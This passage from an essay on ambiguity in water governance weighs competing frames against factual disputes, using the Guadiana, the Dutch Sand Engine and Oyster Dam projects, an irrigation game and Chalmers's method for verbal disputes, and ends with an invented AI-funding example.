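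The strategies that Dewulf and Biesbroek recommend overlap in the same way. They suggest filling gaps in knowledge through joint fact-finding and shared model-building, which also bring the parties together. They suggest negotiating new rules when nobody can predict which rules will apply, and say this may also help when the parties interpret existing rules differently. They say only that more information is "not likely" to reduce ambiguity. That is a reasonable expectation about how people behave, but it leaves open the possibility that a striking discovery could sometimes change how people see the whole problem.

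### Frames as probabilities and preferences

A different objection accepts that frames exist but holds that ordinary decision theory already covers them. A Bayesian represents a person's beliefs as probabilities, which change as evidence comes in, and represents what the person cares about as utilities, numbers that show how good each outcome would be. The expected utility of an action is then

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

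where a is the action, o is a possible outcome, p(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the person takes the action, and u(o) is its utility. The sum covers all the outcomes.

If two people rank the actions differently, they must differ about the probabilities, the utilities or both. On this view, a person's frame is a model of how the world works plus a set of preferences. People can disagree empirically about the model or disagree in values about the preferences, which leaves nothing for a third kind of uncertainty to explain.

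Suppose a water authority can close illegal wells or leave them open. Closing them costs the farms some income, which has utility F, but saves the wetland with probability p. Leaving them open is certain to destroy the wetland. If a surviving wetland has utility V, closing the wells is the better choice whenever p × V is greater than F.

Let F be 1 for everybody. A farmer thinks closure has a 30 per cent chance of saving the wetland, which he values at 2. Multiplying these gives 0.6, which is less than F, so he opposes closure. A conservationist puts the chance at 80 per cent and the value at 5, which gives 4, so she supports it. If a study convinces the farmer that her 80 per cent is right, his figure rises to 1.6 and he changes his mind, so the apparent clash of frames was a dispute about fact. If he had valued the wetland at only 1, his figure would have been 0.8 after the study and he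 would still have opposed closure, which would have revealed that they disagreed about values.

The same method clarifies a large argument in climate policy. Economists reduce, or discount, the value of future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. According to Taebi and colleagues, William Nordhaus used a rate of 5.5 per cent a year and favoured adapting to climate change later, while Nicholas Stern used 1.4 per cent and favoured large efforts to limit it now. A million dollars of damage in a hundred years counts for about $4,700 today at Nordhaus's rate and about $249,000 at Stern's, more than fifty times as much. Two people with the same climate model could therefore want opposite policies because they use different discount rates.

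Taebi and colleagues describe one side as taking the discount rate from actual market returns, while the other brings in ethical arguments about future people. The two sides disagree about what the rate is for as well as how high it should be, and a formula that contains only the rate leaves out the disagreement about its purpose.

Decision analysts already have a term for some of these situations, Robert Lempert's "deep uncertainty". Taebi and colleagues explain that it covers cases in which people weight the criteria for a decision differently or have different utility functions. They find it too narrow to cover normative uncertainty, partly because people often do not know what they will value in future. A person's stated preferences may also differ from those their choices reveal, leaving it unclear which utilities the analyst should use.

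The Bayesian account has a more basic difficulty when the parties do not share a list of possible outcomes, because the formula needs that list before anyone can supply the numbers. In Ellsberg's urn, a player may not know how likely black is, but does know that the ball will be red, black or yellow. On the Guadiana, the parties disagree about what belongs on the list. A farmer may include harvests, incomes and the cost of water, but not the wetland.

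An analyst can add the wetland to the farmer's calculation with a utility of zero. This may correctly predict his vote, but it misrepresents what he thinks. A zero implies that he considered the wetland and found it worthless. He may be fond of it but believe that a decision about irrigation rights is the wrong place to protect it.

A Bayesian can reply that the list was too short and should also have included whether the authority has decided something outside its proper business. This reply often works, and making a longer list is useful in itself because it forces people to say what they object to. But some objections are to the form of the list.

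For example, communities in northern New Mexico jointly maintain irrigation ditches called acequias. According to an account that Brugnach and Ingram quote, the associations that run the ditches resist transferring water rights elsewhere because a transfer takes away labour and participation in this shared work, as well as water. An economist could include lost labour and a weaker community in the calculation, but would then be treating water and community as separate goods and asking how much of one would compensate for losing some of the other. Many members see the two as parts of a single way of life. Similarly, a person who considers water a human right may deny that any price could justify taking it away. An analyst who treats these things as goods to be traded off has adopted one side's frame before calculating anything.

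Norton and colleagues identify a related gap in Walker's scheme. Before running a model, somebody has to turn goals into decision criteria and then into observable quantities. "A healthy river" might become the flow at one gauge. Afterward, somebody has to combine different people's preferences, perhaps through cost-benefit analysis. Each person can use the formula above to find the best action by their own standards, but it does not determine whose utilities should count for the valley as a whole.

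The Bayesian account probably explains more of what water researchers call ambiguity than they acknowledge, and it usefully separates the facts in a dispute from the preferences. It is least helpful when people cannot agree on what the options and outcomes are. A sceptic could fairly say that these people have a conceptual disagreement about which question to ask. But an analyst who sees reasons for several lists of options and outcomes has to choose one before she can assign any probabilities, and she may reasonably be unsure which to choose.

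### Who decides that a frame is valid?

The concept needs some standard for which frames count, because otherwise any mistake would create ambiguity. Brugnach and her colleagues call rival frames "potentially valid" or "legitimate", and Brugnach and Ingram write of "sensible and valid ways of knowing reality". It is hard to decide who should apply these words, and how.

Brugnach and Ingram come closest to proposing a test when they discuss where a claim originated. They warn that outside interests can present their own views as the experience of local people, and say the only remedy is to reveal the real source. That would expose an irrigation company posing as a farmers' association, but not an honest error, such as a village's belief that its aquifer will never run dry.

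Every obvious choice of who should judge the frames has a problem. If hydrologists decide, they keep control over which knowledge is admissible, and Brugnach and Ingram want them to share that control. If people judge their own frames, nearly every frame will pass. If the parties judge together, a majority can dismiss a frame that threatens it. In practice, whoever convenes the meeting may settle much of the question by choosing whom to invite.

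In some passages of their paper, Brugnach and Ingram criticise decision makers for treating scientific facts as things to discover, and prefer to see reality as something that relationships continually create and recreate. Taken literally, this would make it hard to call anybody's account of a river false. But Brugnach and Ingram do not go that far. They call the assumptions of conventional water management "flawed", and they allow that flooding may be an incontrovertible problem.

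It is more workable to judge a frame's factual claims separately from its choice of what matters. Brugnach and Ingram note that holders of traditional knowledge may combine knowledge of where fish spawn with the judgement that nobody should alter the spawning ground. A biologist can check the location, and if it is wrong, the judgement may still apply to the right one. But someone who opposes a well only because they expect it to poison the river has no objection left once tests show that it will not.

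On this reading, people can accept that a problem is ambiguous and still reject false claims about it. Farmers, for example, may have a defensible view of what the river is for and still be wrong about how quickly the aquifer refills. The danger is that people will call a whole frame valid and then treat everything in it as beyond question.

Conversely, experts may reject a true claim. The ditch riders who manage the acequias know from experience how raising or lowering a gate affects different parts of the system. Official data often rely on averages from a few monitoring sites, and soil and slope can make a particular place very different from the average. Brugnach and Ingram are right that managers should listen to such people. But this is mostly a reason to use more sources of evidence, and it would hold even if everyone framed the problem the same way.

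### Several disagreements in one class

Another problem is that some of the disagreements ambiguity covers are much more likely to be settled than others. Brugnach and Ingram give an example in which everyone agrees that a watershed floods. Environmentalists want to leave room for the water on the floodplain. Developers want to build a dike, which would mean moving some of the local people, and others want whichever solution uses resources most efficiently. These groups agree on the relevant fact, so their disagreement is largely about values.

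Suppose everyone at a meeting wants sustainable farming, but by that some mean farming that the aquifer can support and others mean farming that can support a family. Their disagreement is conceptual. Two hydrologists, on the other hand, might accept the same well measurements but disagree about why the water table fell, one blaming pumping and the other a run of dry winters. This dispute is empirical, because better measurements might show who is right.

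All three cases could count as ambiguity, because in each one several sensible people understand the situation differently. Yet the hydrologists need more data, the people at the meeting need to explain what they mean, and the groups by the river may have to bargain or vote. If needing different strategies makes uncertainties different in nature, ambiguity should itself divide into at least three natures. Anyone who rejects that inference cannot use the need for a different strategy to establish ambiguity as a third nature.

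Brugnach and her co-authors have said that they wanted to offer a way of thinking that would help people manage water, not a theory to be proved. One can judge a practical classification without deciding whether its categories exist in nature. Taebi and colleagues likewise call their four sources of normative uncertainty a "pragmatic heuristic" and allow them to overlap.

This is a fair reply to the logical objections, but it gives up part of the original claim. The claim that ambiguity has a different nature is about what ambiguity is, and usefulness alone cannot show that. The reply also requires evidence that the tool improves practice. Dewulf and Biesbroek themselves call for more research on how effective the strategies are and when people use them.

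A single broad class is also useful in practice. At the start of a dispute, nobody may know how much of it concerns facts, words or values, and the parties may disagree about that too. Calling the situation ambiguous can remind an official to find out what people think the problem is before she commissions a study. She still has to separate the disagreements before choosing what to do about each.

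The best answer to the charge that ambiguity is only disagreement is that ambiguity requires the frames to be defensible. A farmer who thinks the conservationist is wrong disagrees with her but remains certain. If he comes to think that her view is as reasonable as his own, and cannot say why his should prevail, the disagreement has become uncertainty, at least for him, because he now has a reason to be less sure about what should happen in the valley.

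This account describes something narrower than a state of society, but it explains why the validity of frames matters so much. It also implies that a meeting where people come to understand one another's frames might leave most of them less certain, even as it made a joint decision easier to reach. On Dewulf and Biesbroek's scale, that understanding should instead bring them closer to clarity.

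## What can be done when frames differ, and what happened when it was tried?

If ambiguity deserves its own category because it calls for different remedies, it matters whether those remedies work. In *More is not always better*, Brugnach, Dewulf and colleagues (2011) identified five strategies: rational problem solving, persuasion, opposition, negotiation and dialogical learning. People already use some of these when they disagree about a river. In later papers, Brugnach and her co-authors clearly prefer dialogue.

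### Five strategies

Rational problem solving assumes that one frame is better than its rivals and that evidence can show which. Experts build a model or carry out research, and the results support one view over the other, according to Enviweb's *Tackling ambiguity in the management of natural resources*, a summary of the 2011 study. Officials can then defend their decision by pointing to the data. This approach works if the parties disagree about something the experts can measure. Otherwise, the experts only add weight to the frame they happen to share. Craps and Brugnach (2015), in *A relational approach to deal with ambiguity in multi-actor governance for sustainability*, add that different parties tend to call on different specialists. A farmer's agronomist and a conservationist's ecologist may both do sound work and still increase the number of competing interpretations.

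Persuasion also starts from one preferred frame, but the persuaders try to win others over through campaigns, lobbying and education, as the environmental organisation WWF did on the Guadiana. When it succeeds, people share a frame and can act together. The persuaders learn little, though, so if their frame left out something important, the people they persuade leave it out too. Persuasion is likely to fail with people who distrust the messenger or who would lose a lot by agreeing.

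In opposition, one party imposes its frame and others resist with protests, vetoes or refusal to follow the rules. Enviweb notes that opposition often occurs where there is a history of confrontation. Each side assumes that the other will not listen. Opposition produces winners and losers rather than a shared understanding, so the result may last only as long as the balance of power behind it. Still, it may be the only option for people who have not been invited to take part in discussions.

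In negotiation, the parties keep their own frames and try to reach a deal. A farmer might accept a meter on his well in return for a secure quota and still believe that the water is his. Each party shares information in ways that serve its own position. Brugnach and Ingram distinguish "integrating" deals, from which everybody gains, from "distributive" ones, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They recommend negotiation where relations are too hostile for open dialogue. It fails when a party refuses to bargain or believes that what is at stake should not be traded.

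Dialogical learning is meant to change the frames themselves by connecting them into one that all participants can use. A neutral facilitator may help, or the group may build a model together or play a game in which people take each other's roles. Brugnach and Ingram say that participants need not agree on what the problem is, as long as they reach a solution they can all accept. But dialogical learning requires people who can question and listen to each other and are open to change, and polarised groups have few such people. It can also be slow. Enviweb reports that on the Guadiana, a shared vision was "beginning to emerge" after a decade.

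Craps and Brugnach sort the five strategies by how far people act together. They associate rational problem solving and persuasion with unilateral control, in which a government or company has the power to decide. They think this may work for simple problems, where the results are predictable and most people agree on which ones they want. Negotiation and opposition belong to what they call transactional governance, in which several parties defend separate interests. They credit this approach with the Western welfare state, but say it has left much of humanity without decent living conditions. Dialogical learning belongs to "co-creative" governance, in which the parties begin with what they have in common.

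Opposition fits awkwardly into this scheme because it takes at least two sides, yet a veto or an ignored quota needs nobody's cooperation. In practice, it may be more useful to sort strategies by whether they require the other side's consent. An agency can commission a study, run a campaign or overrule its critics without that consent, but it cannot negotiate or hold a dialogue alone. An agency that can get its way alone therefore has little reason to choose these slower strategies, unless somebody else can stop it.

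### Two Dutch flood defences made of sand

The most detailed study of these strategies in use is *Analysing the cascades of uncertainty in flood defence projects* (van den Hoek, Brugnach and colleagues, 2014). It covers two pilot projects in Building with Nature, a Dutch programme whose engineers use wind, waves and currents to help protect the coast. Flood defences built this way are easier to adapt than concrete ones, but their behaviour is harder to predict.

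The larger project was the Sand Engine, an artificial peninsula of 21.5 million cubic metres of sand near the village of Ter Heijde. Contractors built it between March and July 2011, and the sea and wind were supposed to spread the sand along the coast over the next 20 to 50 years. The other project, the Safety Buffer Oyster Dam, dealt with erosion caused by the movable barrier across the Eastern Scheldt. The barrier keeps out sand from the North Sea, so the tidal flats behind it are wearing away. Two government agencies and an environmental organisation planned to put 425,000 cubic metres of sand in front of about two kilometres of the dam to rebuild a flat that shelters the dam from the waves.

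For the Oyster Dam, the researchers attended one meeting of the project's knowledge team and one of its stakeholder board. They then interviewed ten stakeholders and six people who worked on the project. For the Sand Engine, they attended three public information meetings and held nine interviews. They checked what they heard against project documents.

They sorted the uncertainties into incomplete knowledge, unpredictability and ambiguity, then judged how important each one was. An uncertainty counted as important if it could seriously harm the project's progress and came up in several interviews and meetings. A possible €500,000 increase in the budget would be serious enough, but a possible one-day delay would not. All of the most important uncertainties were ambiguities.

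This result is striking because the Building with Nature engineers had expected gaps in knowledge and the unpredictability of nature to be the main obstacles, as *Building on uncertainty*, van den Hoek's doctoral thesis (2014), reports. But the method made the result more likely. The interviewers at the Oyster Dam asked people about the topics that mattered most to them and had caused the hardest discussions, which tends to bring up disagreements. The measure of harm also counted delays, extra costs and cancellation, and a quarrel can stop a project before anyone has moved any sand, whereas an unexpected current can do damage only afterwards. The finding therefore shows what threatened the projects during planning, but it does not show that ambiguity matters more than the weather to whether the coast will hold.

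All nine Sand Engine interviews were with people who had helped develop or maintain it, so its critics' views come from public meetings, documents and the people they were criticising. The foundation that ran the Building with Nature programme also paid for the research.

### How an unpredictable current becomes a quarrel

After identifying the important ambiguities, van den Hoek and colleagues traced each one back to the uncertainties behind it and called the result a cascade of interrelated uncertainties. The term comes from climate research, where it describes how uncertainty grows from one step of a calculation to the next. For example, a climate model gives a range for sea level rise, a coastal model adds its own errors, and planners then add a wider safety margin than the original range would have required. In the Dutch version, one kind of uncertainty can also lead to a different kind.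 Nobody can predict the weather over a newly made sandbank, and therefore the currents around it or how safe it will be to swim there. Engineers may see this uncertainty as a risk to manage, while residents may see it as a reason not to build.

Mussel and oyster growers have beds near the Oyster Dam. Dredging stirs up fine sediment, which in certain weather and tides could drift over a bed and suffocate the shellfish. The new sandbank would also lose sand over time, and the currents were too unpredictable for anyone to say where it would go. Faced with the same uncertainty, the mussel growers were fairly sure that the sandbank would not harm them, while the oyster growers saw it as a threat to their business.

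The project team began by inviting everybody affected. This worked reasonably well for the dredging. The growers and fishermen wanted a site from which sediment was unlikely to reach them, and the group agreed on two locations after several proposals failed. The dredgers would work only in favourable tides and weather, with close monitoring.

The sandbank itself was more difficult. The oyster growers stayed away from the meetings and opposed the project in the regional press and politics. Their representatives eventually met the project team, which agreed to abandon its design and draw up a new one with them. The team had already promised to compensate anyone who suffered unforeseen damage. The currents were still as hard to predict, but these commitments changed who would bear the cost of any damage, which may have been what the oyster growers cared about most.

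Local politicians feared that sand from the Sand Engine peninsula would drift into the entrance of Scheveningen Harbour, make it shallower and hurt business there. They disagreed with the project team about the peninsula's location and shape. The team chose to persuade them that the project would not harm the harbour. According to Van den Hoek's thesis, the two sides also agreed on what to do if ships had trouble getting in. The politicians may therefore have accepted the project because they believed the team, or because there was now a plan in case the team was wrong.

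Extending the coast seaward widens the body of fresh groundwater under the dunes and changes how it flows. The local drinking water company worried that its pumps would become less efficient and, worse, that water from a polluted part of the dunes would mix with its supply. The project team had an environmental impact assessment and thought a few minor measures would be enough. It answered the company's questions, but the company raised them again when it saw the draft permit. The company wanted another study and was ready to file an official complaint if it did not get one. By then a budget deadline was close, and a long delay could have ended the project.

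The team gave in and commissioned the study, which found that without preventive measures the Sand Engine could indeed significantly affect groundwater and drinking water. A team member told van den Hoek that the team's knowledge and the engineering firm's "just wasn't sufficiently accurate". After negotiating with the company, the team installed a drainage pipe and pumping station to keep the groundwater at its original level. It also changed the design of the nearby beach and arranged to monitor the groundwater.

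In this case research helped to settle an ambiguity, which counts against the simple rule that it cannot. Van den Hoek and colleagues repeat that rule early in their paper, citing the 2011 study. They explain the result by the cascade. The disagreement grew out of missing knowledge about groundwater, so filling that gap removed the reason to disagree.

A less flattering explanation is that the dispute was empirical from the beginning. The company and the project team both wanted clean drinking water. They disagreed about whether a peninsula of sand would threaten it, which a groundwater study could determine. Van den Hoek himself writes that the team came to see the company's view as "the correct one", which is inconsistent with treating it as one of several valid frames.

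Even so, the dispute was about more than groundwater flows. The team thought it already knew enough to go ahead, but the company, which would have to live with a polluted supply if the team was wrong, disagreed. How much evidence is enough depends partly on who will suffer from a mistake. The study gave a clear result, so the two sides didn't have to settle this question. If it had found a very small chance of pollution, they could have accepted the figure and still disagreed about whether to build.

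At the Oyster Dam, talking settled a disagreement that was partly about a fact. The project would add sand to a tidal flat, burying the worms and other small animals living there, and nobody knew how quickly they would return. A local environmental group found this unacceptable. In meetings with the group, the project team learned that it expected the sand to cover the whole flat, although the design covered only half. Once the team had explained this and its reasons for the project, the group dropped its opposition. The group also stopped asking for more research on how fast the animals would recover, and came to see the project as a chance to find out.

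A difference of frame is easier to see in how an organisation of amateur fishermen saw the same burial. They regarded the worms as free bait and wanted somewhere else to dig. They held a permit for the flat and argued that the team owed them a replacement, while the team pointed out that the government could withdraw the permit for flood safety. The two groups eventually agreed on another digging area. A perfect forecast of the worms' recovery would have interested both groups, but the team still would not have known whether to treat the worms as wildlife or as bait.

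These cases suggest that an official should not choose a strategy based on the label alone. Van den Hoek and colleagues draw a similar lesson, treating every link in a cascade as a place where someone could intervene. If talks about swimming safety fail, a manager could try to forecast the currents or change the shape of the beach instead. But the researchers observed only some of these interventions and suggested others afterwards.

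### Who gets a study and who gets overruled

Residents who feared for the safety of swimmers formed a committee called Stop the Sand Engine, and a large political party took up their case in parliament. The residents believed accidents were certain, and they also worried that dredgers might bring ammunition from the Second World War to the beach. The authorities had paid fishermen to dump it at charted sites 18 kilometres out, but some had thrown part of it overboard soon after leaving harbour. The project team thought lifeguards, warning signs, sonar scans and grids on the dredging ships would keep both risks under control. According to the team, the committee declined its invitations to talk. The responsible ministry then overruled the opponents and went ahead.

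The question came back once the peninsula was in place. In April 2012 lifeguards reported fast and potentially dangerous currents, and the regional government closed off a channel with a small stone dam, against advice to avoid stone and preferably do nothing. In July it decided that a swimming ban was no longer necessary. During one weekend in August, lifeguards carried out about 80 rescues and one person died of a heart attack, and the ban returned at once. A supporter of the project could take the 80 rescues as proof that the lifeguards were doing their job, while an opponent could take them as proof that the beach was dangerous.

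The residents and the drinking water company both thought that the Sand Engine team was underestimating a danger. The company got a study, a pumping station and a new beach design, while the decision went against the residents. This might be because the company had the better argument, but it also had more leverage, since its complaint could have delayed the project past a budget deadline. The oyster growers had leverage too. Several people told van den Hoek that the Oyster Dam project could not go ahead without at least the informal support of the shellfish trade. Dredging in the estuary also needed its own permit, which those affected could easily appeal against, whereas the Sand Engine's sand came from ten kilometres out in the North Sea under an existing national permit.

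Van den Hoek's thesis concludes that the power of the people involved mainly determined how the projects handled an ambiguity. It also traces most of the ambiguities to conflicting beliefs about the project, because the parties' interests did not seem to conflict. The idea of several equally valid frames therefore explains less than one might expect. If the parties wanted compatible things but disagreed about what the sand would do, many of their disputes may have been at least partly empirical. Their power then helped decide whose beliefs the team investigated.

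Brugnach and Ingram had made a broader criticism along these lines two years earlier. They argue that inviting everybody to a meeting does not make up for unequal power, because people arrive with different amounts of money, skill and experience with official procedures. Choosing the participants and rules is also political. An official who takes part may have less freedom than she appears to, since her agency has a narrow mission and depends on the interests that support it. Citing the conflict researcher Barbara Gray, they say that conflicts of interpretation about water often go unresolved and widen the differences in power, which can make participation futile.

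They also describe a ranking of kinds of knowledge. Natural science has the most authority, other social scientists rank below economists, and practical and traditional knowledge come near the bottom. In their example, the oil sands of northern Alberta, the national and provincial governments see a source of oil, exports and jobs. For the aboriginal people of the area, the land provides food and has a spiritual meaning, and its loss would threaten their traditional knowledge and religion. If the decision depends on a calculation of barrels and wages, the aboriginal people's view hardly counts, even if they attend every meeting.

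This is a serious problem for the five strategies, because a stronger party can use any of them to get its way. It can choose which study to commission, pay for the campaign, wait longer in a negotiation or appoint the facilitator of a dialogue. As a remedy, Brugnach and Ingram propose "blended knowledge", which different kinds of people would produce together, from framing the question to drawing the conclusions. In the Dutch case, that would have meant involving the drinking water company before the impact assessment rather than after it, which van den Hoek also calls a missed opportunity. But an agency has to give up some control to work this way, and Brugnach and Ingram acknowledge that experts who benefit from the present arrangements have a reason to resist.

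### Has anyone tested the strategies since?

The Dutch cases cannot show which strategy works best, because there were only two projects, both in one country, and the researchers had no similar projects to compare them with. The Oyster Dam team relied mainly on participation and the Sand Engine team mainly on studies and technical measures. Comparing the two does not help much, because they worked under different permits with different neighbours, and both projects went ahead.

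Neither team set out to use the idea of a cascade. Van den Hoek drew the cascades himself and then asked what the teams could have done if they had known about them. *Embracing ambiguity in climate change adaptation for more effective responses* (Brugnach and van den Hoek, 2023) re-examines the same two projects with the same framework. It reports that the framework gives managers more flexibility, helps them anticipate conflicts and offers opportunities for new relationships and solutions. *How do uncertainties impact the implementation of nature-based solutions for coastal adaptation?* (2023), a summary from Brugnach's research institute, BC3, lists these benefits as results of the study. They are plausible, but they come from looking back at finished projects, and a conflict is easier to anticipate when one already knows that it happened.

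Brugnach, de Waard and colleagues (2021) made more controlled comparisons in a laboratory experiment, reported in *Relational quality and uncertainty in common pool water management*. Groups of five people in Montpellier played farmers along an irrigation canal. About 100 units of water entered the canal each round, and each unit a player took was worth one unit of the game's money. The player at the top took water first, and the one at the bottom got what was left. The players could also pay to maintain the canal. If the group spent five units of money or less, half the water leaked away. Above that, the share that arrived rose steadily with spending, reaching 100 per cent at 25 units.

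This created a conflict between each player's interest and the group's. Within that range, each extra unit of spending saved about 2.5 units of water in the next round. If the players shared that water equally, each would get half a unit, so the player who paid would lose half a unit while the group gained one and a half. Any player could also protest by cancelling everybody's earnings for a round.

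During the first ten rounds, some groups could not communicate, some could chat privately with anyone in the group, and some could chat privately only with partners the researchers had chosen. Players who could choose their partners trusted the others more, were more satisfied and spent more on the canal. Players with assigned partners did not spend statistically significantly more than those who could not communicate. The silent groups also began to spend more after ten minutes of open discussion, followed by ten rounds of unrestricted chat. The average contribution of the player at the bottom of the canal rose from 0.97 to 3.07 units.

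Players who could chat freely also gave less importance to uncertainty, for example about how much water the others were taking. Brugnach and colleagues nevertheless call their evidence on this point mixed. After the open discussion, players in both versions that had allowed chat from the start gave more importance to uncertainty about what others would spend. The researchers describe the work as a pilot and say future studies need more observations.

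The experiment supports the practical advice to let people choose whom they talk to, but it provides much less evidence about ambiguity because the players had no rival frames. They all read the same rules, earned the same kind of money and knew what the canal was for. They were uncertain about the water supply and one another's behaviour, and seeing each other's accounts would have removed some of that uncertainty. To test the five strategies, researchers would have to give the players different ideas of what the canal was for, perhaps by telling some that it fed a wetland, and then compare groups that negotiated with groups that received a study.

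## How can a difference of frame be told from a dispute about facts?

The drinking water company and the Sand Engine's engineers disagreed about how a peninsula of sand would affect the groundwater, and a late study showed that their dispute was mostly factual. An official who had recognised this earlier could have ordered the study well before the budget deadline. Four tests can help to distinguish a difference of frame from a dispute about facts in advance. They require little more than a conversation, but each can mislead.

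### Would the dispute survive the same evidence?

A mediator can list the findings each side relies on and ask both sides to suppose all the findings are true. If they would then agree about what to do, their dispute is empirical. But if a farmer says he would keep pumping water even knowing for certain that the wetland was dying, more research on it will not change his mind.

A dispute that survives this test may still be factual, because people can read the same evidence and reach different conclusions. Suppose two hydrologists disagree about whether pumping caused a fall in the water table. One starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that it did, and the other thinks 1 per cent. They then see a measurement that is ten times as likely if pumping caused the fall as if it did not. By Bayes' rule, each should multiply their odds by ten, which raises the first estimate to about 91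 per cent and the second to about 9. Both have reasoned correctly, and more evidence would bring their estimates closer. After four independent measurements of this kind, both would be more than 99 per cent sure.

The mediator can partly avoid this problem by asking the parties to suppose that they agree on the answer, not just on the evidence. But people then have to predict how they would react to news they do not expect, and during a conflict they have a reason to say that nothing would change their position.

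### Are they answering the same question?

Each side writes down the question it thinks the decision has to answer. The two sides then swap questions, and each says whether answering the other's question would also settle its own. On the Guadiana, a farmer might write "How can the district get enough water for its crops?" and a conservationist might write "How can the wetland survive?" A new pipeline might answer the farmer's question without answering the conservationist's, which suggests that their frames differ.

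The result depends on how broadly people word their questions. Everybody in the valley asks what to do about the river, but hardly any of them ask what a permit for a 40-metre well should cost. It helps to ask for a question specific enough that both sides would recognise an answer to it.

People can also use the same words while asking different questions. Pluchinotta, Salvia and Zimmermann (2022), in *The importance of eliciting stakeholders' system boundary perceptions for problem structuring*, compared how several groups understood the regeneration of Thamesmead, a district of London. They warn that people who mention the same factor may still disagree about what causes it and what follows from it.

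People who ask different questions are not always in dispute. A botanist and a tax inspector can ask different things about the same piece of land for years without quarrelling. They have something to quarrel about only when a single decision or budget has to serve them both.

### Does it vanish without the contested word?

People sometimes think they disagree about facts when they disagree only about the meaning of a word. In *Verbal Disputes*, David Chalmers (2011) calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means. His first example, from William James, is about a man who walks quickly round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? He does if "go round" means passing from its north to its east, south and west, but not if it means being first in front of it, then beside it,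 then behind it. Everybody agrees on where the man and the squirrel went, so distinguishing the two meanings settles the dispute.

It is hard to separate meanings when nobody can define the word. Chalmers therefore proposes a "method of elimination", which works without definitions:

1. Ban the word that may be causing the trouble.
2. Using the remaining words, look for a sentence about which the parties still disagree, and not just verbally. This disagreement must be part of the original one.
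3. If there is such a sentence, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was probably only about the word.

One way to tell them apart is to drop the disputed word and see whether any disagreement remains. Two people who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may find they have nothing left to dispute once they stop using the word "planet". If they disagree about whether a man is a murderer, they can drop the word "murderer" and still disagree about whether he stabbed the victim.

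Some people on the Guadiana say that water is scarce, and others say that the authorities manage it badly. If they had to argue without the word "scarce", they might find that they disagree about how much rain reaches the aquifer, which is a question for hydrologists. Or they might agree on all the volumes of water and still disagree about who should use less.

The method can also expose false agreement. An essay on Read the Sequences, a website about reasoning, suggests banning the term "Artificial Intelligence" and asking people to describe what they expect to see, without words such as "computers" or "think". People who seemed to share an idea may then find that their expectations conflict.

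Chalmers allows one exception, which he calls vocabulary exhaustion. If a language had only one moral word, such as "good", banning it would leave people unable to state a moral disagreement, but the disagreement could still be real. He thinks such cases are rare in English and involve only very basic concepts. They matter here because arguments about frames often depend on what is good or fair. The parties' failure to restate such an argument in other words is only weak evidence that it was merely verbal.

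Chalmers points out that whether an act counts as "torture" can greatly change how a community regards it, even if everyone agrees on what happened. In such cases, distinguishing the word's meanings does not end the argument.

### Can they name a crux?

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. To find one, each party privately writes down what it would have to learn to change sides. If both name the same question and expect different answers, they know what to investigate.

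Chalmers gives a strict version of this test when he explains what makes one dispute part of another. If the parties are reasonable, agreeing that the smaller claim is true would lead them to agree that the larger one is true, and agreeing that the smaller claim is false would lead them to agree that the larger one is false. A claim that meets both conditions is a crux for everyone involved, but it may not be a factual one. Whether an aquifer can refill within ten years is an empirical question, but whether a wetland has any claim to water that a farmer needs is not.

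Some factual disputes have no single crux. Suppose a farmer opposes closing the wells because he thinks closure would not save the wetland, would bankrupt his neighbours and would only free water for another province. If each reason alone is enough for him, no single answer will change his mind, although hydrologists and economists could investigate all three. A party can also cheat by naming a question that nobody can answer, and so appear open-minded without risking having to change their mind.

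### An invented example

Vera and Tomas are invented members of a council that funds work on AI. They have to decide whether to put a possible catastrophe or present harms first. Each puts catastrophe first if

p × C > H

where p is the probability of a catastrophe, C is the weight it would have if it happened, and H is the weight of present harms on the same scale. H needs no probability because these harms are already happening. The table shows three versions of their dispute, with H at 20 wherever the comparison makes sense.

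| Version | Vera's p × C | Tomas's p × C | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| They give different probabilities | 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 | 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 | Empirical |
| They give different weights | 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 | 0.10 × 100 = 10 | Value |
| Tomas denies that catastrophe is a separate event | 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 | No agreed meaning for p | Conceptual |

In the first version, Vera's 100 is more than 20 and Tomas's 10 is less, so she puts catastrophe first and he does not. They agree on C and H, and with those values catastrophe comes first whenever p is above 0.02. The dispute would therefore end if both put p above 0.02 or both put it below. This makes the dispute empirical, but it may still be hard to settle, because nobody can estimate p by counting past catastrophes of this kind.

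In the second version they agree that p is 0.10, but Tomas gives the catastrophe a weight of 100, so he still puts present harms first. A forecast above 0.20 would change his ranking, but at 0.10 they disagree only because of their weights. Before calling this a value disagreement, Vera should ask him why his weight is lower. If he expects fewer people to die, their disagreement about C is partly about facts. If he expects the same number of deaths but gives less weight to the loss of future generations, they disagree about values.

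In the third version, Tomas says that surveillance and loss of work gradually take away people's power to run their own societies, and that the catastrophe is the sum of these harms, not a separate event still to come. When Vera asks for its probability, she means the chance of a distinct future event. Tomas cannot give her a number without accepting her description, and if he subtracts H from the total, he removes part of what he means by catastrophe. They could stop using the word "catastrophe" and list outcomes instead, such as the death of a billion people before 2100. If Tomas gives each outcome a probability, some of the dispute becomes empirical, but if he objects that the list divides one process into separate events, the conceptual disagreement remains.

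The water researchers would clearly call the third version ambiguity, because Vera and Tomas disagree about whether one element of the problem is part of another. They would probably include the second as well, since Dewulf counts it as a difference of frame when people agree on what an issue includes but put different things at its centre. Brugnach and Ingram's example of the flooded watershed is similar. The first version should fall under incomplete knowledge or unpredictability, but researchers who study ambiguity have sometimes included such disputes, as with the Sand Engine's groundwater.

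### How researchers find out what people's frames are

To use the four tests, somebody must already know who the parties are and roughly what they think. Researchers usually begin with interviews, and ask each person whom else to talk to. They let people describe the problem in their own words, then look for recurring causes, effects and solutions in the answers.

*Integrating Problem Structuring Methods And Concept-Knowledge Theory For An Advanced Policy Design* (Pluchinotta, Giordano and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from Kokkinochoria, a potato-growing district in south-eastern Cyprus. Seawater has entered its aquifer, and a pipeline brings water from wetter parts of the island. One interviewee compared the pipeline to a bus with 50 seats. The district needed 30 of them at first, but now, the interviewee said, the passengers are "sitting on the roof". Anyone could check the factual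 claim that demand has outgrown supply. But the comparison doesn't show whether the interviewee frames the problem as too little supply or too much demand, so an interviewer would have to ask.

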